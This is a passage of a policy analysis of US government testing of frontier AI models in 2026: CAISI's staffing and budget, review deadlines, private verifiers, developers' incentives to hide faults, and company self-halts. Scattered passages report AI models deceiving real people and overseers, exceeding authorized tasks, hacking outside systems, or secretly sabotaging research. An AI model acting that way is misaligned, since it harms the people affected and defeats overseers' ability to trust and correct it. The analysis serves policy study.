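In June a House committee approved a bill authorizing $20 million a year for CAISI. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced a month later, doesn't mention CAISI and authorizes no money for the new office that would enforce it.

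### Upheaval at CAISI

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the center's head of AI safety, also left that summer. By November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director.

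In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, dated June 26, raised reports of such an order with two White House officials. The ban seems to have been partial. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page under its new name, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16. In July UK AISI published an assessment of Kimi K3 done jointly with CAISI. Both models are Chinese, so the restriction may mainly cover findings about American ones.

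CAISI can still send unpublished findings to the developer, which may be enough to get a fault fixed. But outside researchers can't check its methods, and customers can't learn what it found. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or reported its findings privately.

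In October the White House planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If the center has about 30 people, that is a tenth of its staff. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could give the center's findings more influence, which they need. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export order, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

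More staff might not lead to more testing for misalignment. CAISI is directed to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to its official page, which doesn't mention deception or loss of control.

### Hiring people who can do the tests

IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington at the time. With benefits and overhead, each employee costs about $350,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers in July that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to government for "tours of duty".

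Short tours in government would help with recruitment, but a tester who expects to return to a developer in two years has some reason not to anger it. Burns's removal makes hiring harder still. Few people have trained frontier models outside the companies that make them, and an expert now has to wonder whether having worked at the wrong one will disqualify them.

Security clearances further reduce the pool of possible testers. Testers need one for the classified hacking measurements in the June executive order, but an American clearance can take many months and normally goes only to citizens, which excludes many of the AI researchers working in the country. Most misalignment tests involve no government secrets, so CAISI could give that work to people without clearances.

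Even with better pay, governments would still depend on developers for the unreleased model and the engineers who know how to run it. Testers also use the companies' models to simulate scenarios and grade transcripts. A government could reduce this last dependence by using models from several developers, or open models that it runs itself.

### Review periods and the pace of releases

Governments give themselves much longer to review most other products.

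| What officials review | Time allowed | If officials run out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, under the June 2026 US order | Up to 30 days before partners get it | The developer can go ahead |
| Frontier model, under Warner's bill | 45 days before release | The developer can go ahead |
| Foreign investment in the US | 45 days, plus 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president | The companies usually withdraw and refile, which restarts the clock |
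| New chemical in the US | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The chemical stays off the market |
| New drug in the US | About 12 months, or 8 for a priority drug | The drug stays off the market |

A year of review is short for a drug that can sell for decades, but a frontier model may be its developer's best for only a couple of months. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about two months later, and it released at least eight separately named models between April and early December. A 12-month review of Mythos Preview would still have been going on by then, with at least seven newer models waiting for review.

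Releases by different companies come even closer together. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after Fable 5, and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 followed ten days later. Thirty-day pre-release reviews of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 would have overlapped for 13 days. CAISI has no agreement with Z.ai, so it could have started testing GLM-5.2 only on the day it was released, ten days before the GPT-5.6 review ended.

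Officials could save time on minor updates to a model by rerunning old tests. IFP expects a good set of tests to last many years before it needs major changes. That may be true of questions about chemical weapons, but it seems too optimistic for tests of misalignment, because developers may train later models on the same scenarios, and the models may learn to recognize them.

### Thirty reviews a year

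Suppose five developers each release six major models a year, and each review takes one team four weeks. The 30 reviews would take 120 team-weeks, which is enough work for about 2.3 teams reviewing models 52 weeks a year. If holidays and writing new tests leave each team only 44 weeks for reviews, the work would require about 2.7 teams.

Even that number is too low, because releases bunch together. If release dates were random, the number of reviews open on any day would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.3. The table uses teams of ten and IFP's figure of $350,000 per person.

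| Teams | Staff | Yearly staff cost | Share of days with more open reviews than teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | $10.5 million | 20% |
| 4 | 40 | $14 million | 8% |
| 5 | 50 | $17.5 million | 3% |
| 6 | 60 | $21 million | 1% |

Three teams would probably take up all of CAISI's staff, and five would cost more than its whole budget, even before computing costs. Real releases may also cluster more than random ones, because developers respond to each other's launches.

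Some reviews will take longer than four weeks. Suppose six of the 30 find failures like the example model's, and each of those six needs another 12 weeks to explain them, about as long as UK AISI's investigation of Mythos 5. That adds 72 team-weeks and raises the average number of teams needed from 2.3 to 3.7. Testing models that developers use only internally would add more work.

Computing power could be as scarce as staff. In July UK AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). IFP budgets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, or about $5.7 million of its $84 million total. That is $190,000 for each of 30 reviews. If one run of a long scenario costs $20 (an invented figure), $190,000 pays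 for 9,500 runs, about a third of the 30,000 needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000.

### When the deadline passes

Suppose five models arrive in the same week, and officials have three teams and four weeks to test them. If each team reviews one model and the law lets developers release a model once the deadline passes, three models get a full review and two go on sale untested. If officials split the teams' time equally instead, each model gets about 17 days of a team's work rather than 28.

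If the law makes developers wait, all five models get a full review, but two are released four weeks late. At the $50 million a day assumed earlier for a halt, those delays would cost $2.8 billion, more than 30 times IFP's full budget for CAISI. Hiring two more teams would therefore be far cheaper.

Until 2016, American law let a company start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to decide on each chemical first, which kept unreviewed chemicals off the market. But the change didn't give the agency enough reviewers, and Congress's auditors later found that the agency finished fewer than a tenth of its reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022.

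In 1992, after years of slow approvals, drug companies accepted fees to help fund the FDA's reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Charging the same fee for 30 model reviews a year would raise over $120 million, well above IFP's $84 million. But drug companies agreed to pay because a late review kept their products off the market. AI developers that could release a model before its review was finished would have much less reason to fund faster reviews, and might even gain by answering officials' questions slowly.

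Deadlines can also make reviews worse even when missing one doesn't automatically release the product. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA researchers disputed the data. For AI, a reasonable compromise might combine the limited extension Khan suggested with a clock that stops while officials wait for the developer's answers.

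### Private verifiers

Independent verification organizations could ease the workload of government staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers that the largest developers must hire. A verifier would continually assess the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. It could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office, and could subcontract specialized work but would remain responsible for it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest, funding disclosure, and when a verifier must correct its work or lose its license.

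Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea, defended it in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, June 2026). She argues that giving CAISI more money wouldn't be enough, because nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to call it safe. The best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A legal requirement to hire verifiers would create a market that would draw money and talent into inventing better tests.

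That is a good argument for the long run, and private firms can pay more than the government. In the next few years, though, verifiers would compete with CAISI for the same few experts. Their job would also differ from a pre-release review, because they would assess the company's safeguards as a whole and the bill doesn't require them to test each new model themselves. But they would have access throughout development, so a verifier might learn of the example model's 20 failures months before its release, while the developer was already using it internally.

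Under the standard they would apply, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the example model is worth $50 million a day to its developer and customers, or about $18 billion a year. Read literally, the standard would allow an 18% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, which few people would call safe. The developer would also supply most of the evidence about benefits.

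A verifier would also depend on the company it judges. Because the duty to hire one covers so few developers, the market might have about five customers. If three verifiers shared them, losing one customer could cost a verifier half its income. A verifier that wanted to keep its customer could conclude that a risk was less than imminent or catastrophic, and so avoid having to report it.

There is good evidence that the way companies pay their auditors affects how accurately the auditors report. In a 2013 study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan found that auditors whom factories chose and paid reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually were. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings.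 These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

The FRONTIER Act already bars verifiers from making material misrepresentations and would have Congress's auditors report every year on their independence. The Under Secretary could add the Gujarat safeguards by assigning verifiers to developers at random, paying them from a pooled fee and rotating them every few years, though Congress might have to authorize some of this. Random assignment would work less well with three verifiers than with dozens, and a newly assigned verifier would need months to learn a developer's systems. Rechecking the verifiers' work would still require a few government testers. If verifiers did all 30 reviews and CAISI repeated six of them at four weeks each, CAISI would need about half a team.

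## Why developers cooperate, delay or resist

The large American developers have mostly cooperated with government testers who can only give advice, but they would have less reason to cooperate if a bad result could stop a release. With fines like those in some recent bills, a developer could save a lot of money by hiding a serious fault.

### What developers gain and risk

Government testers sometimes find what a developer has missed, as UK AISI did when Mythos 5 deceived real people. They can also use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers that a company could never collect.

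Testing can also win over customers and recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

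Cooperation may also bring government contracts and reduce the pressure for stricter laws. OpenAI said within three days of the June 2026 executive order that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). This promise committed it to fairly little, because the order gave officials no power to refuse a release. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary programs tend to become "de facto standards of care" once most of an industry has joined. If a model later hurt someone, a court might ask why its developer had skipped a test that its competitors took.

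The most obvious drawback of cooperating is delay. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. A review also reveals trade secrets to outsiders, some of whom may later work for a competitor. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the intellectual property terms before they join. It also points out that someone suing a company might later obtain information the company had shared about security flaws. A test report could be even more damaging because it would show what the developer knew and when.

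A company that submits its model early may lose a month to a rival that doesn't. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers dislike the secrecy of the review framework. That secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat all developers alike.

### Whether hiding a fault pays

Suppose the developer of the example model can either report its 20 failures or hide them. Reporting them leads to a 45-day halt, which costs $2.25 billion on the figures used earlier. Hiding them carries a 50% chance of a fine of $1 million a day for a year, so the expected fine is 0.5 × 365 × $1 million, or about $183 million. Hiding the failures therefore saves the developer about $2.07 billion on average.

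The $2.25 billion includes losses to customers, which the developer may not care about. But hiding the failures still pays if the developer bears more than about 8% of the total. The table's results are for a developer that bears all of the total, and each row describes a change to the starting figures.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.25 billion | $0.18 billion | Hide |
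| 90% chance of detection | $2.25 billion | $0.33 billion | Hide |
| Fine of $10 million a day | $2.25 billion | $1.83 billion | Hide |
| Fine of $15 million a day | $2.25 billion | $2.74 billion | Report |
| A developer that is caught also gets the 45-day halt | $2.25 billion | $1.31 billion | Hide |
| Rivals with the same fault get the same halt | $1.35 billion | $0.18 billion | Hide |
| 15-day halt | $0.75 billion | $0.18 billion | Hide |
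| 15-day halt, same treatment for rivals, and fine of $5 million a day | $0.45 billion | $0.91 billion | Report |

In the rows on rivals, 40% of a halt's cost is assumed to be business lost to competitors. The developer would keep that business if its competitors had to stop too.

Better detection alone achieves little because the fine is so small. Even a developer certain to be caught would rather pay $365 million than lose $2.25 billion by reporting the fault. Larger fines work better, especially if officials also halt the model once they discover the fault. Together, a halt and a fine of $10 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for violating a stop order, would raise the expected cost of hiding the fault to $2.95 billion, making it cheaper to report.

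Shortening the halt lowers the cost of reporting without punishing anyone. But with the original fine, the halt would have to last less than four days for reporting to pay. Combining a short halt, equal treatment and a moderate fine seems more practical than using any one of them alone.

A developer's decision to report a fault also depends on where the resulting halt would apply. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. The maximum EU fine for a company of that size would be 3% of annual revenue, or $1.95 billion, so a 50% chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $975 million. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the cost of a worldwide halt, a 45-day halt in Europe alone would cost $450 million. The company would then do better to report the fault, at least if it expected the Commission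 to impose the maximum fine.

Legal liability for harm could also change whether the company reports the fault. Suppose the fault has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a halt would halve that chance. Hiding the fault then adds $2.5 billion in expected damages, enough to make reporting cheaper. But a company that can pay at most $20 billion faces only $0.5 billion in extra expected damages, so it would still hide the fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool that isn't enough alone because "the incentives do not line up".

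These calculations assume that a company acts like a single person who cares only about money. In practice, concealment requires many employees to stay silent, and some of them joined because they worry about AI. Executives may also fear prison much more than a fine paid by shareholders. Both are good reasons to protect whistleblowers and make deliberate concealment a crime.

### When a developer would rather not know

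A developer can also avoid reporting a fault by not looking for it. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell modeled this problem for ordinary products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, a firm decides whether to pay for information about its product's risks. The law then either requires the firm to disclose what it learned or lets it stay silent, and customers decide what the product is worth to them.

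Mandatory disclosure helps customers if the firm already has the information. But it can discourage the firm from gathering the information, since the firm can no longer keep bad news to itself. Polinsky and Shavell therefore found that voluntary disclosure could sometimes be better for society.

The effect could be large for AI, because bad news might stop sales altogether. Let k be the cost of a set of tests, r the chance that they reveal a serious fault, and H the cost of the resulting halt. With no duty to report, testing costs k. With one, it costs

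k + rH.

If the tests cost $5 million and have a 5% chance of leading to a halt that costs the developer $2.25 billion, the expected cost of testing rises from $5 million to $117.5 million. The developer might still test, since finding a fault early can prevent something worse, but it has a strong reason to choose easy tests. A duty to report therefore works best when someone other than the developer chooses the tests.

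Polinsky and Shavell also found that the type of liability matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm even if it was careful, and in their model it has no reason to hide risks from its customers. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless, and the original problem remains. Amodei favors liability based on fault, which is negligence. Strict liability might encourage more honesty, but the model assumes that firms can pay for the harm they cause, and they may be unable to in a catastrophe.

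*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI developers. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Adding teams, or making them more hostile to one another, can increase the danger. Even giving teams better information about one another's abilities can increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much care it must give up to win.

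That is an argument for sending some test results to the government in confidence instead of publishing everything at once. It is stronger for results about what a model can do than for results about its faults, because news that a leading model keeps deceiving its overseers might make competitors check their own models.

### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies should set up:

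- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but for now they create no legal requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

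David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Wheeler objects that the accord lets developers decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*).

Wheeler's objection seems right, though the accord covers more than earlier American programs did. It expressly includes alignment and applies during training, whereas the June executive order mainly concerned hacking ability before release. If the example model's developer followed the accord, the 20 failures should reach an outside auditor and the board. But the board could decide that monitoring was a good enough fix and release the model on schedule without telling the government. A regulator might later argue that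 a company had deceived the public by making these promises and ignoring them, but the case would be hard to win because the promises are so general.

### Where the companies stand on a blocking power

Anthropic has most clearly supported a legal power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. When the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline days later, the company objected to the method but not to the idea. It said such a power needed a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). In November Amodei proposed that the government should also be able to block the training and internal use of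 frontier models.

Anthropic used to be more cautious about regulation. In 2024 it asked California lawmakers to greatly narrow the parts of SB 1047 that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. Amodei says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so the company supported disclosure rules first and wanted stricter ones once the dangers were clearer.

OpenAI's position has also changed, though it is less clear. In June it proposed mandatory testing with no power to block a release. In September it asked Congress for mandatory rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A gate could mean a test that a model must pass or, as in OpenAI's June proposal, one that it only has to take. The company has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside safety reviews (CBS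 News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill's July text includes an emergency stop power, which suggests that OpenAI would accept a narrow one, although it may support the bill for its audits without supporting every section.

Google, Meta and xAI have been less explicit. All three signed the accord, which mentions possible legislation but not a power to block models. There is some older evidence in their responses to SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Meta opposed the bill, as OpenAI did, and Google asked for substantial changes. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said California should probably pass it. Meta has also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. These positions suggest that Meta would be the most likely of the five to resist a blocking power, but the companies' views may have changed in the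 two years since SB 1047, and Musk's personal views may not bind xAI.

A company's support for regulation can be self-interested, since rules that match what it already does cost its competitors more. Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei was asking Congress to impose his own proposals on every frontier developer, and that they had been received coolly outside Anthropic. Still, Anthropic takes a risk by supporting a blocking power, because its own models were the ones the government took offline in June.

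### Developers that stopped themselves

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after its own tests. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards for alignment, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 28). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

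The case closely resembles that of the example model, as both had bad test results shortly before a planned release. OpenAI held the model back without an order. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

On November 30 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

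In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thought this was slightly too low. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, the group expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

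Those estimates measure lost time, which wasn't quite Anthropic's goal. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and would use its computers for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could settle the question if the company let them publish what they saw.

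The two decisions are good evidence that a developer can stop without going out of business, even in a close race, but much weaker evidence that developers will stop whenever they should. OpenAI wrote the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, ran the tests and could have changed its mind. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so shelving an update was cheaper than losing its only good product. The public is also more likely to hear about a model that a company held back than about one it released despite a bad result.

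The same company can also behave very differently from month to month. According to Basu, the New York Times reported the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that same day that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects shareholders to make such decisions harder. Anthropic had already gone public when it announced its delay.

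Even Amodei doesn't want to leave these decisions entirely to companies. Lifland sees many huge problems with a government blocking power, including disputes over evidence that nobody can yet settle. He still supports it because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Given these cases, his conclusion seems the more reasonable one, because a legal power would matter most when a developer was unwilling to stop.

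### Whether a halt only helps rivals abroad

Opponents of a halt often argue that if one country stops its developers, developers in other countries will catch up. Americans who make this argument mostly have China in mind. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 45-day halt would use up about an eighth of a 12-month lead, a quarter of a six-month lead or half of a three-month lead.

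A stop order against one model sets the country back less than a halt to the whole American industry would. If an order delays a model by 45 days, the developer loses 45 days of sales. But if another American company would have released an equally good model 30 days after the first was due, the country waits at most 30 days for a model that good. The developer's domestic competitors gain the most. So a company has a stronger case for complaining about unequal treatment than for warning that the country will fall behind.

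A government can apply the same rules to foreign developers by covering every model sold in its market, as the EU does. China's own registration process usually takes longer than a 45-day halt, though it wouldn't slow a Chinese company's research.

How a halt affects a developer's lead also depends on what the model would have contributed. A model that secretly sabotages its developer's research is a poor way to stay ahead. A halt may also protect the lead if it gives the developer time to secure the weights, since thieves who copied the model could erase that lead at once.

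Governments have other ways to preserve a lead, such as restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on this subject, and agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

The argument is much stronger against a long halt. Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than the American lead, he thinks it would probably also require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first.

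Officials could hold back the example model for 45 days without settling that disagreement. Each renewal of the order would bring them closer to having to settle it, especially if every American developer's models had the same fault. The two governments would then have good reason to compare their evidence. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The governments could use a hotline to warn each other about a dangerous fault, but it wouldn't oblige either of them to stop a model.
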